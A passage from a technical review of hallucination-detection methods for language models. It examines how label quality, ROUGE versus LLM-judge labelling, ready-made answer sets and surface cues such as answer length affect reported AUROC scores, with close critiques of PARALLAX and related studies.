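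Of the changes they made, equal weighting probably hurt performance little, since Du and colleagues lost only 1.4 points when they tried it. The choice of layer is a more likely cause. Adding up the scores from all layers, including the poor ones near the top and bottom, lowered HaloScope's AUROC from 0.786 to 0.658. Nobody has tested how averaging over tokens affects HaloScope.

The version in *PARALLAX* may hardly be HaloScope at all. The paper describes it as measuring reconstruction error, which is the part of a hidden state that the main directions fail to capture. The original measures the part they do capture. For a centred hidden state $\mathbf{f}$ and $k$ main directions $\mathbf{v}_j$,

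$$\|\mathbf{f}\|^2 = \underbrace{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\langle \mathbf{f}, \mathbf{v}_j\rangle^2}_{\text{captured}} + \underbrace{\Big\|\mathbf{f} - \sum_{j=1}^{k}\langle \mathbf{f}, \mathbf{v}_j\rangle\,\mathbf{v}_j\Big\|^2}_{\text{reconstruction error}}.$$

HaloScope's score is a weighted form of the first term. An answer that lies far out along the main directions gets a high score from the original method but can have a reconstruction error of zero. *PARALLAX* also mentions a later rerun with corrected official code, so its description may not match the code that produced the final score of 0.51.

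The gap for SAPLMA on RAGTruth is harder to explain. Li and colleagues got between 0.70 and 0.78 on their four main models, so the choice among those models doesn't account for a score of 0.46. Part of the gap arises because Li and colleagues reverse any ranking that scores below 0.5. Doing the same here would turn 0.46 into 0.54 and reduce the gap from 32 points to 24.

Chance can't account for the rest. *PARALLAX* held out 100 of its 500 answers for testing. On a test set of that size, a detector that guesses at random would usually score between 0.38 and 0.62, well below 0.78. *PARALLAX* also implements SAPLMA with logistic regression instead of a small neural network, but SAPLMA did well on TruthfulQA in both studies. The main remaining possible explanations are who wrote the answers and who labelled them. Li and colleagues used the model's own answers, labelled by GPT-4o-mini, while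 *PARALLAX* used answers that came with the dataset, labelled by human experts.

*PARALLAX* concludes that every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth and that none is significantly better than chance. But its main results include a score of 0.78 for one of its own methods, a classifier based on how much hidden states vary between samples, so it is too early to call RAGTruth an unsolved problem for detectors that use hidden states.

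### A meta-study without pooled scores

A meta-study could in principle collect published scores along with their settings and estimate how much each setting contributes. Belikova and Rykov call *Mycelium* a meta-study, but it doesn't pool any detector scores. Instead, it classifies benchmarks in three ways:

- Provenance is where the hallucinations come from. A model may produce them in ordinary use, researchers may provoke them (for example by withholding a document the model needs), or they may write them into the text.
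- Typology is which kinds of error the labels distinguish. Some benchmarks only mark answers as hallucinated or not, while others separate contradictions of a source from unsupported additions.
- Granularity is whether the labels apply to whole answers, separate claims or marked stretches of text.

Belikova and Rykov write the score of a detector $d$ on a benchmark $B$ as

$$S(d;B) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mu_B\big(\Pi_{B\leftarrow d}(d(x,y,E)),\,\ell\big)\big],$$

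where $x$ is the input, $y$ the answer, $E$ the available evidence and $\ell$ the label. $\Pi_{B\leftarrow d}$ converts the detector's output into the form the benchmark needs, and $\mu_B$ is the measure of success. Suppose a detector scores single words and the benchmark labels whole answers. Someone has to decide whether an answer gets the average of its words' scores or the highest one, and that decision becomes part of the result. Obeso and colleagues made such a choice when they scored each name or date by its highest-scoring token.

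The formula shows why scores from different benchmarks need not be comparable, but not how large the differences are. Belikova and Rykov measured only one source of variation, the choice of metric for marked stretches of text. They used 154 English examples from Mu-SHROOM, a dataset in which about 11 people marked the hallucinated parts of each answer. One person might mark "in 2019" and another only "2019". Belikova and Rykov treated each person's marks in turn as a detector's output and compared them with all the text marked by at least one other person.

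The same marks scored 0.07 on a measure that requires identical boundaries, 0.46 on one based on character overlap, and 0.75 on a new measure that accepts any mark inside a longer one. When the reference included only characters that most of the others had marked, the first score rose to 0.29 and the last fell to 0.41. A paper could therefore report very different results for the same detector output.

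This experiment doesn't explain the gaps in AUROC for HaloScope or SAPLMA, because those tests give each answer a single label, with no span boundaries for annotators to disagree about. A detector can also get a perfect score of 1.00 on the new measure by marking one character inside each hallucinated stretch, which would score 0.03 on character overlap, so Belikova and Rykov recommend reporting the new measure together with a measure of overlap.

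## How do flawed correctness labels change the results?

Every AUROC in the previous sections depends on correctness labels. Checking thousands of answers by hand is slow, so researchers usually label them automatically by comparing each one with a reference answer. Many have used a rule based on shared words, which marks a lot of correct answers as hallucinations. Such mistakes can raise or lower a detector's score.

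### Labels from word overlap

Chin-Yew Lin designed ROUGE in 2004 to evaluate summaries. The version called ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, though not necessarily side by side. If that sequence has $\ell$ words, the answer has $n$ and the reference has $m$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\ell}{n}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\ell}{m}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\ell}{n+m}.$$

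A common rule labels an answer as a hallucination if its $F_1$ is below 0.3.

*The Illusion of Progress* gives the example of a model that was asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and replied, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference is "1813". The two texts share one word, so $F_1$ is 2/13, or 0.15, and the rule labels the answer a hallucination. When the reference is a single word, every answer of more than five words fails. The rule also passes some wrong answers, such as "23 episodes", which scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes".

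The threshold varies between papers. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) lists several that use 0.5 instead of 0.3. At 0.5, an answer can have at most three words to count as correct when the reference is one word. Some of these papers require a score above 0.5, which would make "23 episodes" wrong, and others require a score of at least 0.5, which would make it right.

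### What changed when an LLM judge replaced ROUGE?

Janiak and colleagues, who wrote *The Illusion of Progress*, scored the same detectors twice, once with ROUGE-L labels at a threshold of 0.3 and once with labels from an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B each answered about 11,600 questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD without its passages, and NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions. The prompt asked for answers "as briefly as possible". The table shows the AUROCs for two of the six combinations of model and dataset:

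| Detector | Mistral, NQ-Open, ROUGE | Mistral, NQ-Open, judge | Llama, TriviaQA, ROUGE | Llama, TriviaQA, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.733 | 0.789 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 | 0.563 | 0.636 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.769 | 0.832 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.752 | 0.734 |
| Effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.717 | 0.660 |
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.760 | 0.691 |

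Effective rank measures how many directions the hidden states spread over. Answer length is a baseline that simply treats longer answers as more suspicious.

The paper's headline figure is a 45.9% drop in perplexity's score with Mistral on NQ-Open, calculated by dividing the 26.8-point drop by the new score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%. Some scores rose, including those for perplexity and semantic entropy with Llama on TriviaQA.

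ROUGE had the largest effect where answers were long. It counted only 7.8% of Mistral's NQ-Open answers as correct, while the judge counted 39.0%, so ROUGE rejected at least four-fifths of the answers the judge accepted. The few answers ROUGE accepted were necessarily short, so a detector could score well by separating short answers from long ones. With ROUGE labels, answer length did better than every other detector in the table, and semantic entropy ranked fifth of six. Semantic entropy ranked first with the judge's labels.

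When the prompt included five examples with short answers, the two labelling methods agreed more closely. ROUGE labelled 28.1% of Llama's NQ-Open answers as correct, and the judge labelled 29.2% as correct. Perplexity's average AUROC on Llama was 0.78 with either set of labels.

Answer length was still somewhat predictive of errors under the judge's labels, because wrong answers tended to be longer. With the example prompt, the average length of ten sampled answers reached an AUROC of 0.71 on Mistral, close to semantic entropy's 0.73. A paper that reports 0.70 for a new detector should therefore show that the detector outperforms answer length on the same answers.

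The AUROC of 0.852 for perplexity may be misleading. On Mistral, perplexity had a correlation of −0.42 with answer length, so longer answers looked more certain. Since ROUGE labels long answers as hallucinations, perplexity should have ranked them the wrong way round and scored below 0.5. Yet none of the 216 AUROCs in the paper's full results is below 0.5, which suggests that the code reverses any ranking that scores below 0.5, as Li and colleagues did in *OpenHalDet*. If so, treating high perplexity as a sign of hallucination would have given an AUROC of 0.148 with these labels. This explanation is uncertain because the correlation might come from a different prompt than the AUROC.

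Three people checked 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers to find out which labels were better. The counts given here are the only ones that fit the published error rates. The annotators called 70 of the answers hallucinations, and ROUGE and the judge each caught 67 of those. But ROUGE also flagged 100 of the 130 correct answers, while the judge flagged 24. ROUGE's precision, the share of flagged answers that the annotators also called hallucinations, was 0.40, compared with 0.74 for the judge. The paper's discussion of this test says ROUGE has high precision but misses many hallucinations, the opposite of what its table and abstract report.

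Janiak and colleagues drew the 200 answers largely from cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed. Based on the counts, there were between 76 and 130 such cases. The sample shows that ROUGE's mistakes are mostly false alarms, but it overstates how often ROUGE is wrong on ordinary answers.

### Random errors and shared biases

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out how label errors affect AUROC. Suppose a detector's true AUROC is $A$. Let $a$ be the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and $b$ the share of answers labelled as hallucinations that really are hallucinations. If the errors have nothing to do with the detector's scores, a pair of one answer from each labelled group falls into one of these cases:

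- Both labels are right, with probability $ab$. The detector orders the pair as labelled with probability $A$.
- Both labels are wrong, with probability $(1-a)(1-b)$. The detector orders the pair as labelled with probability $1-A$.
- One label is wrong. Both answers are then correct or both are hallucinations, so the chance is ½.

Adding these up gives a measured AUROC of

$$\hat{A} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (a+b-1)\left(A-\tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

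If 10% of the answers labelled correct and 10% of those labelled incorrect are mislabelled, a true AUROC of 0.85 becomes 0.78. Every detector's AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same apart from chance variation. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) derives the same result for equal error rates.

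Labelling errors lower the measured AUROC more when hallucinations are rare. Suppose that 10% of the answers are hallucinations and that a labeller gets a random 10% of all answers wrong. Half of the answers it labels as hallucinations are then correct, and a detector with a true AUROC of 0.85 scores only 0.67. A labeller's accuracy alone therefore isn't enough to tell how much it distorts the scores.

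Random labelling errors can only pull a detector's score towards 0.5. ROUGE mislabelled far more of Mistral's answers than the judge did, yet all the detectors in the table scored higher on NQ-Open with ROUGE labels, so ROUGE's errors must have been related to the detectors' outputs.

Santilli and colleagues prove that when labelling errors are correlated with a detector's scores, they distort AUROC in a way that depends on the detector. The measured AUROC is too high if the labeller tends to reject correct answers that the detector also scores as suspicious, and too low if the labeller's errors run opposite to the detector's scores. Length is the clearest example of a shared bias, but the proof applies to anything that affects both labels and scores, such as rare words.

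An invented test set shows how large the effect can be. It has 50 short correct answers, 50 long correct answers, 50 short hallucinations and 50 long hallucinations. A flawed labeller catches every hallucination but also flags every long answer. Three detectors would then score as follows:

| Detector | True AUROC | AUROC with flawed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Unsupervised score that is unrelated to length | 0.85 | 0.73 |
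| Probe trained on the flawed labels | 0.59 | 0.95 |

Answer length is unrelated to truth here, but under the flawed labels it outperforms a good unsupervised detector. The probe has access to both length and the information in the unsupervised score. It learns to flag every long answer, because all of them are labeled "hallucination", and uses the other information only to rank the short ones. The flawed labels make the probe appear 22 points better than the unsupervised detector, when it is actually 26 points worse. Comparisons between supervised and unsupervised detectors are therefore especially sensitive to biased labels.

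### Seven ways to label the same answers

Santilli and colleagues then tested seven labelling methods on answers from four models with about 7 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and SimpleQA. Three of the methods count shared words, and two compare vectors computed by a language model. The other two are an LLM judge (Qwen2.5-72B) and AlignScore, the trained model that Stacey and colleagues used in their transfer tests.

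The ranking of the eight detectors depended on how the answers were labeled. Baselines that used only answer length were competitive under word overlap and vector similarity, but came last under AlignScore and the LLM judge. Those two methods also agreed best with human judgments of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B. Four annotators per answer decided whether it meant the same as the reference, without using their own knowledge.

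ROUGE-L recall came third. It ignores the length of the answer, so the sentence about *Pride and Prejudice* gets a perfect 1. But "1811, 1812 or 1813" would also get a 1, because recall doesn't penalise wrong guesses alongside the right one.

Labels biased against long answers favour MSP, because MSP is the probability of the whole answer, which falls with length. This bias probably doesn't explain why MSP did so well against transferred probes in the tests by Stacey and colleagues, since their labels came from AlignScore, which showed no length bias here. But AlignScore may have other biases. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that using its labels ranked detectors differently from using any other labelling method they tried, though they used a small version of AlignScore with default settings.

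They also tested how much a researcher could improve a detector's apparent rank by choosing favourable labels. When they averaged results over several LLM judges, perplexity was among the top three of 14 methods in 12.5% of cases. When they chose the labels that favoured perplexity most, the share rose to 44%. For answer length, the share rose from 31% to 56%. Choosing the best of several options usually helps a little by chance, but these increases are large enough to change a paper's conclusion.

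Some labels are wrong because of how the scoring software works. Common code for ROUGE-2, which compares pairs of words, returns zero if either text has fewer than two words. The code for BLEU, another overlap measure, needs at least four. An answer of "1813" would therefore score zero against a reference of "1813". Ielanskyi and colleagues point out that most references in these datasets are one or two words long.

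### How reliable are LLM judges?

Some studies report almost perfect agreement between LLM judges and people. Goloburda and colleagues had a person label 50 answers from each model for each type of question and found agreement of 98% to 100%. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports that the judge made one mistake in 100 checked outputs, on a long paraphrased answer. Agreement was lower in the sample that Janiak and colleagues drew largely from disagreements, where the judge matched people on 173 of 200 answers (86.5%).

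Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics: The Mirage of Hallucination Detection*, found weaker agreement on dialogue and question answering. They tested six types of automatic measure against existing labels on five sets of ready-made answers, whose wording can itself give away the label. Their LLM judge, which they call GPT-4, is GPT-4o-mini, the same model used as the judge in *The Illusion of Progress* and *OpenHalDet*. In these tests, the judge scored 0.66 to 0.84 on weighted $F_1$, where guessing scores about 0.50 to 0.56.

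The judge had the best average of any measure, at 0.74, compared with 0.72 for a combination of several measures. This ranking is rough because the 0.72 is an area under the precision-recall curve and the 0.74 is on a different scale.

The "mirage" comes from sets with many hallucinations. On two of the five sets, two of the measures labelled every answer a hallucination, yet still agreed with much better measures on most answers. If 80% of the answers in a set are hallucinated, labelling all of them as hallucinations is right 80% of the time but gives no information about individual answers. A high agreement rate therefore means little unless the share of hallucinated answers is also known.

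Even a capable judge can give the wrong labels if its prompt asks the wrong question. Valjakka and colleagues distinguish judging reference support, where any unsupported addition makes an answer a hallucination, from judging factual correctness, where only a contradiction or a false specific claim does. With "1813" as the reference, the labels would be:

| Answer | ROUGE-L at 0.3 | Reference support | Factual correctness |
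|---|---|---|---|
| "1813" | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| "1813, by Jane Austen" | Correct | Hallucination | Correct |
| "1813, by Mary Shelley" | Correct | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| The 12-word sentence quoted earlier | Hallucination | Hallucination | Correct |
| "1815" | Hallucination | Hallucination | Hallucination |

A judge that applies the first criterion strictly would thus reject the same correct sentence that ROUGE rejects.

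Valjakka and colleagues tested seven judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 900 answers to questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA. One person labelled all the answers for factual correctness, and a second labelled 300. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All the automatic labels agreed with the first person substantially less than the second person did. For most combinations of judge and answering model, asking the judge whether an answer was factually correct, rather than whether the reference supported it, improved agreement and reduced false alarms. The size of the bias depended on more than how capable the judge was.

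The same problem affects the other studies to some degree. In three of their prompts, Kulkarni and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated if it adds to the reference, even when the answer is fully consistent with the reference. In *OpenHalDet*, Li and colleagues tell the judge to flag "fabricated facts" but say elsewhere that unsupported content counts as a hallucination, so it is unclear how the judge treats true additions. They describe the labels as consistent and scalable rather than certified by people.

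Answers with extra details are also longer, so this kind of judge can bring back some of the length bias it was supposed to remove. Janiak and colleagues' judge made 24 false alarms and missed only three hallucinations in the 200 checked answers, which fits this pattern. If those mistakes were unrelated to the detectors' scores, they would lower a true AUROC of 0.85 to 0.75. The sample has unusually many difficult cases, so the loss on ordinary answers is probably smaller. Still, the judge may account for some of the modest performance reported for unsupervised detectors.

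A judge's verdicts can also change from one run or prompt to the next. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that with a single judge, a detector's AUROC could have a standard deviation of up to 0.04, so two papers could differ by several points just because they used different judges. Averaging the AUROCs from four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten judges helped little further. But averaging won't remove a bias that all the judges share, such as rejecting answers that add true information because of how the prompt is worded.

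*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) criticises the common practice of treating a judge's output as the truth, and proposes building the judge's error rates into the estimate. The formula above would allow a similar correction for AUROC. Researchers could hand-check a sample from each labelled group to estimate $a$ and $b$, then solve for $A$. This works only if the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's scores, which researchers would have to test separately for each detector.

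### Is a refusal a hallucination?

Models sometimes say they don't know the answer. Janiak and colleagues count these refusals as hallucinations, while Li and colleagues leave them out. Kulkarni and colleagues found that Gemma models often declined to answer and got good scores from the judge as a result, so their evaluation counts at least some refusals as non-hallucinations.

Deng and colleagues have their judge identify refusals as a separate category before they reduce the labels to two. They argue that a judge with only two options is more likely to confuse an admission of uncertainty with a factual error.

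Counting refusals as hallucinations matters most for models that refuse often. With examples in the prompt, Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions and 924 of the 4,150 SQuAD questions. On each dataset, refusals made up about 27% of the answers Janiak and colleagues counted as hallucinations. Without the examples, Mistral refused only two TriviaQA questions, so counting them as hallucinations made no practical difference.

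Counting refusals as hallucinations can raise or lower a detector's AUROC. Suppose refusals make up 27% of the answers labeled as hallucinations. A detector with an AUROC of 0.70 on real errors and 0.95 on refusals would score 0.77 overall. But if the model refuses in all ten samples, semantic entropy is close to zero, so the detector treats the refusal as unlikely to be a hallucination. A detector with the same AUROC of 0.70 on real errors but only 0.30 on refusals would score 0.59 overall.

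Leaving refusals out avoids this, but it gives each model a different set of questions and can discard correct replies. The judge's instructions in *OpenHalDet* include a question about the core temperature of the planet Kepler-186f, for which the accepted answer is "Unknown". A model that says it lacks the data is right, but Li and colleagues use that reply as their example of an abstention, so it would not count in the AUROC. Another example lists "I have no comment" among the accepted answers to a question about the richest person who didn't finish high school. That reply would meet the rules for both a correct answer and an abstention.

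## What do test sets with ready-made answers measure?

Researchers can avoid labelling a model's answers by using a test set whose answers already have labels. The model reads these answers instead of writing its own, and the detector uses the model's probabilities or hidden states. This is quick, and every model gets the same texts. But measurements taken while a model reads another writer's text reveal little about how uncertain it would have been when writing its own answer. The wording of ready-made answers also often gives away which ones are false.

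### Who wrote the answers?

| Test set | Correct answers | Hallucinated answers | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering | HotpotQA | ChatGPT, told to write a wrong answer | How each answer was made |
| TruthfulQA pairs | The researchers | The researchers | How each answer was made |
| HaluBench | Mostly existing datasets | Mostly ChatGPT and GPT-4o, on instruction | Mostly how each answer was made |
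| RAGTruth | Six language models | The same six models | Human annotators |

*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) took 10,000 questions and their right answers from HotpotQA, then had ChatGPT write two wrong answers to each question and pick the more plausible one. One question asks for the political party of the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972. The right answer is "Conservative", and ChatGPT's wrong answer is "Labour Party". Because ChatGPT was asked for wrong answers, they may not resemble the mistakes a model makes when asked for the right one.

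*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) contains 817 questions with right and wrong reference answers. The references were originally for marking a model's free-form replies. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* explains that many of them paraphrase one another to cover the different ways a model might reply. Detector studies often use one right and one wrong reference per question as the answers to be scored.

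*Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024) introduced HaluBench, which has 14,900 answers. Of these, 10,000 are from HaluEval and 900 are from RAGTruth. The other 4,000 come from four datasets on finance, Covid-19, biomedical research and general reading comprehension. Half of these 4,000 are the original answers, and GPT-4o changed the other half just enough to contradict the source.

*RAGTruth* is the only one of the four made up of ordinary model mistakes. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2 answer questions from retrieved passages, summarise news and describe businesses from structured data. Two annotators marked the unsupported words in each of the 17,790 answers, and agreed 91.8% of the time on whether an answer contained a hallucination. A detector that reads the hidden states of any other model, such as Llama 3, still works with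 ready-made answers.

### Reading another writer's answer

Suppose a model assigns probabilities to two possible answers for each of ten questions. It always gives one answer 0.9 and the other 0.1. The right answer gets 0.9 on eight questions and 0.1 on the other two.

On a ready-made test that includes both answers to every question, low probability is a good sign of a hallucination, with an AUROC of 0.80. Most of the wrong answers have a probability of 0.1, so the model would rarely generate them. If the model instead gives its most probable answer to each of the ten questions, every answer has a probability of 0.9, including the two wrong ones, so the AUROC is 0.5. The ready-made test therefore mainly measures how well low probability identifies mistakes the model would rarely make.

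A low probability can also just mean that the text's writer chose different words than the model would have. A model that would have written "The Conservative Party" may give a low probability to "Conservative", even though its uncertainty is only about the wording.

Test sets with ready-made answers can underrate detectors based on sampling. Semantic entropy is computed from answers the model samples for a question, so it gives the right and wrong answers in a pair the same score. Its AUROC over a set of pairs is therefore exactly 0.5, even if it would work well on the model's own answers.

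Hidden states can differ between true and false text regardless of who wrote it, which gives supervised probes more signal to learn from. But what they learn may not transfer to a model's own mistakes. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, labelled hallucinations in texts that models had generated and in texts that people had edited to contain errors. Probes trained on the edited errors did poorly on the generated ones. In the pilot by Lee and colleagues, a direction learned from ready-made pairs also failed on a model's own answers.

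A test set with ready-made answers is fair for a developer who wants one model to check text written by another. Its questions can also be reused in a different kind of test. Deng and colleagues keep HaluEval's passages and questions but have each model write its own answers, without showing it ChatGPT's wrong ones.

### How wording gives the label away

*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a classifier could spot wrong answers without seeing the question. The classifier used six features of each answer, none of which measures whether the answer is true: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its word count, its average word length and how often it repeats words.

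The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.973 on HaluEval's question-answering pairs, mainly because ChatGPT's wrong answers are much longer than the right ones. When Li, Cheng and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether answers in this set were hallucinated, it was right only 62.6% of the time. A classifier can therefore do well on this set by learning the style of the answers, even though the set is hard for a model that tries to check the facts.

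On TruthfulQA the six features reached 0.715, and the most useful cue was negation. According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones, and that cue alone gives an AUROC of about 0.60. It is partly legitimate, because the questions are about misconceptions and the right reply to one is often "no". But a detector that relies on it would still fail on questions where the truthful answer is "yes".

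Namjoo and colleagues also showed that classifiers trained on a model's hidden states pick up these cues. They trained one on Llama-3.2-3B's representations of TruthfulQA's answers and tested it on 131 new pairs with the style reversed, so the false answers had the negations, hedges and extra words. It chose the true answer in 26.7% of these pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. On 131 pairs written without regard to style, it was right 63.4% of the time. Removing the 314 TruthfulQA pairs that most reinforced the cues raised its accuracy on the reversed pairs to 45.0%, still no better than guessing.

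Controlling for length alone can therefore miss most of the problem. Lee and colleagues found that answer length had an AUROC of only 0.55 on TruthfulQA, and concluded that it couldn't explain their probes' scores of about 0.94. The probes also scored far above the 0.715 from six features, but a probe can use many more features. Their TruthfulQA set has 4,135 answers, or about five per question. Unless the training split keeps all the answers to a question together, a probe can be tested on a paraphrase of an answer it was trained on.

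RAGTruth has a different cue, the identity of the model that wrote each answer. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives hallucination rates for RAGTruth's question-answering part that range from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama 2 7B. The counts published by Niu and colleagues imply that ranking every answer in RAGTruth by its model's overall hallucination rate would give an AUROC of 0.74, and ranking by model and task together would give 0.84. Neither ranking uses the text of the answers. A probe could therefore score well by recognising GPT-4's style rather than detecting hallucinations.

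### What PARALLAX tested

In May 2026, Khizar Hussain and Murat Kantarcioglu of Virginia Tech argued in *PARALLAX* that cues like these explain much of the field's reported progress. They tested 22 detection methods on six datasets: the four described above, a set of questions about court cases, and MedHallu, in which a language model wrote the wrong answers to medical questions. The study covers 12 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, but they ran all the methods only on Llama-3.3-70B. For the other 11 models, they ran four methods on two datasets.

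A detector that uses only the similarity between texts served as a control. The supervised probe, DRIFT, takes the hidden states from four layers, computes the difference between each pair, and feeds the results into a logistic regression. For Llama-3.3-70B, this gives the regression 49,164 numbers in all.

These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. The five detectors below the control train on truth labels.

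| Detector | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-similarity control | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.89 | n/a | 0.77 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| PRISM | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Answer expectation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
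| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| HaloScope | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| MIND | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| P(True) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| EigenScore | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
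| Average log-probability | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

Answer expectation compares the hidden states just before and just after the answer. Activation variance measures how much hidden states vary between ten samples.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu divide the datasets into two groups. They say the prompt contains the answer in HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and the legal set. They describe RAGTruth and HaluBench as "live-generation" sets, in which the model responds freely, and base their main conclusions on these. When they reran DRIFT on HaluEval with answers the model generated itself, its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. On HaluBench, SAPLMA and DRIFT both averaged 0.879 over the 12 models, compared with 0.557 for SelfCheckGPT. On RAGTruth, they report that no detector worked.

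### Do its conclusions hold up?

The control has a puzzling definition. For each question it computes

$$s = \cos\big(\mathrm{tfidf}(r_{\mathrm{hal}}),\ \mathrm{tfidf}(r_{\mathrm{ref}})\big),$$

where $r_{\mathrm{hal}}$ is the hallucinated answer and $r_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference. The function tfidf turns a text into a list of word counts that gives rare words more weight, and the cosine is 1 for identical lists and 0 for texts with no words in common. This compares the two answers with each other, so both get the same score. Used as a detector, it would have an AUROC of 0.5, so the published 0.98 must come from some other calculation.

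Comparing each answer with the reference wouldn't be a fair control either, because the correct answer is the reference and would score a perfect 1, which gives away the label. *PARALLAX* doesn't explain how it scored single answers. Its conclusion about HaluEval still holds because Namjoo and colleagues scored answers one at a time and got almost the same result, 0.973. They also found strong cues in MedHallu (0.821) and weaker ones in TruthfulQA (0.715).

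HaluEval stores the correct and hallucinated answers separately, and Li, Cheng and colleagues showed models one answer at a time when asking them to spot hallucinations, so the claim that these datasets put both answers in the prompt is wrong for HaluEval. A diagram in *PARALLAX* shows a prompt with both answers, marked "Correct" and "Hallucination", but the paper's methods section describes a prompt followed by one response. If the experiments used the prompt in the diagram, some of the inflated scores come from the study's own format.

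#### The drop from 0.96 to 0.62

DRIFT plausibly does worse on a model's own answers, but the size of the drop is unreliable. The study gives DRIFT's HaluEval score as 0.96 in the main results, 0.91 in a table of verified scores and 0.64 in the transfer results. Starting from 0.64, there would be almost no drop. The study also doesn't describe how the new answers were labelled. Switching to a model's own answers changes the wording, the mistakes, their share of the test set and the source of the labels, so the whole 34-point drop can't be attributed to surface cues.

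#### The 0.91 on HaluBench

None of the 12 models wrote HaluBench's answers, and most of those answers were labeled according to how they were made. Two-thirds of the full HaluBench set comes from HaluEval, where Namjoo and colleagues recovered the labels from the six features with an AUROC of 0.971. *PARALLAX* shows the control near 0.50 on the live-generation sets in one diagram, but its main results report 0.77 for HaluBench and no value for RAGTruth.

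Suppose the study's 500 answers have the same two-thirds share of HaluEval. A detector that classified 90% of the HaluEval answers correctly by their style, and gave all the others the same middling score, would have an AUROC of 0.86, which is most of the way from chance (0.5) to 0.91. Two other results also suggest an easy cue. The best method did as well with 20 training examples as with 400, and SAPLMA scored about the same with Gemma-3-4b's hidden states (0.895) as with those of Qwen2.5-72B (0.885). On TruthfulQA, where surface cues are weaker, it scored much higher with the larger model (0.874) than with the smaller one (0.634). But HaluBench also supplies a source text, and small models may be good at detecting contradictions with it.

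SAPLMA's scores on HaluEval and HaluBench are hard to reconcile. If the sample had the same mix, then in 44% of the pairs of one hallucination and one correct answer, both answers would come from HaluEval. If SAPLMA ranked those pairs as well as it did on HaluEval (an AUROC of 0.54) and ranked every other pair correctly, it would score only 0.80 on HaluBench. Either the sample had a different mix, or the study presented the same kind of answer differently in the two tests.

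#### Label-free detectors at "near chance"

According to the text, MIND, HaloScope and semantic entropy probes stay near chance on HaluBench, but each scored 0.67 in the main results. Guessing would rarely score that high even on 100 answers, and the published confidence intervals are narrow enough to suggest that the scores cover all 500. These detectors trail SAPLMA by 24 points, but they may have picked up the same surface cues less well than SAPLMA did, so the gap doesn't show how far they would trail on a model's own mistakes.

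The results for sampling methods are even less informative. According to the notes on reproducibility, all generation used a temperature of 0, which makes ten samples of an answer identical. EigenScore would then be useless, which fits its score of 0.50 on four of the six datasets. But activation variance would also be zero for every answer, and it scored 0.78 and 0.82 on two of the datasets, so the notes can't be right for all the methods.

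Activation variance had an AUROC of 0.27 on TruthfulQA, which the study attributes to models confidently repeating popular myths. The data split may be a simpler explanation. If the samples depend only on the question, the right and wrong answers in a pair have identical features. The study split its data by label, so one answer could be in the training set and the other in the test set. A classifier that memorised the first would then misclassify the second, which pushes the AUROC below 0.5.

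#### The failure on RAGTruth

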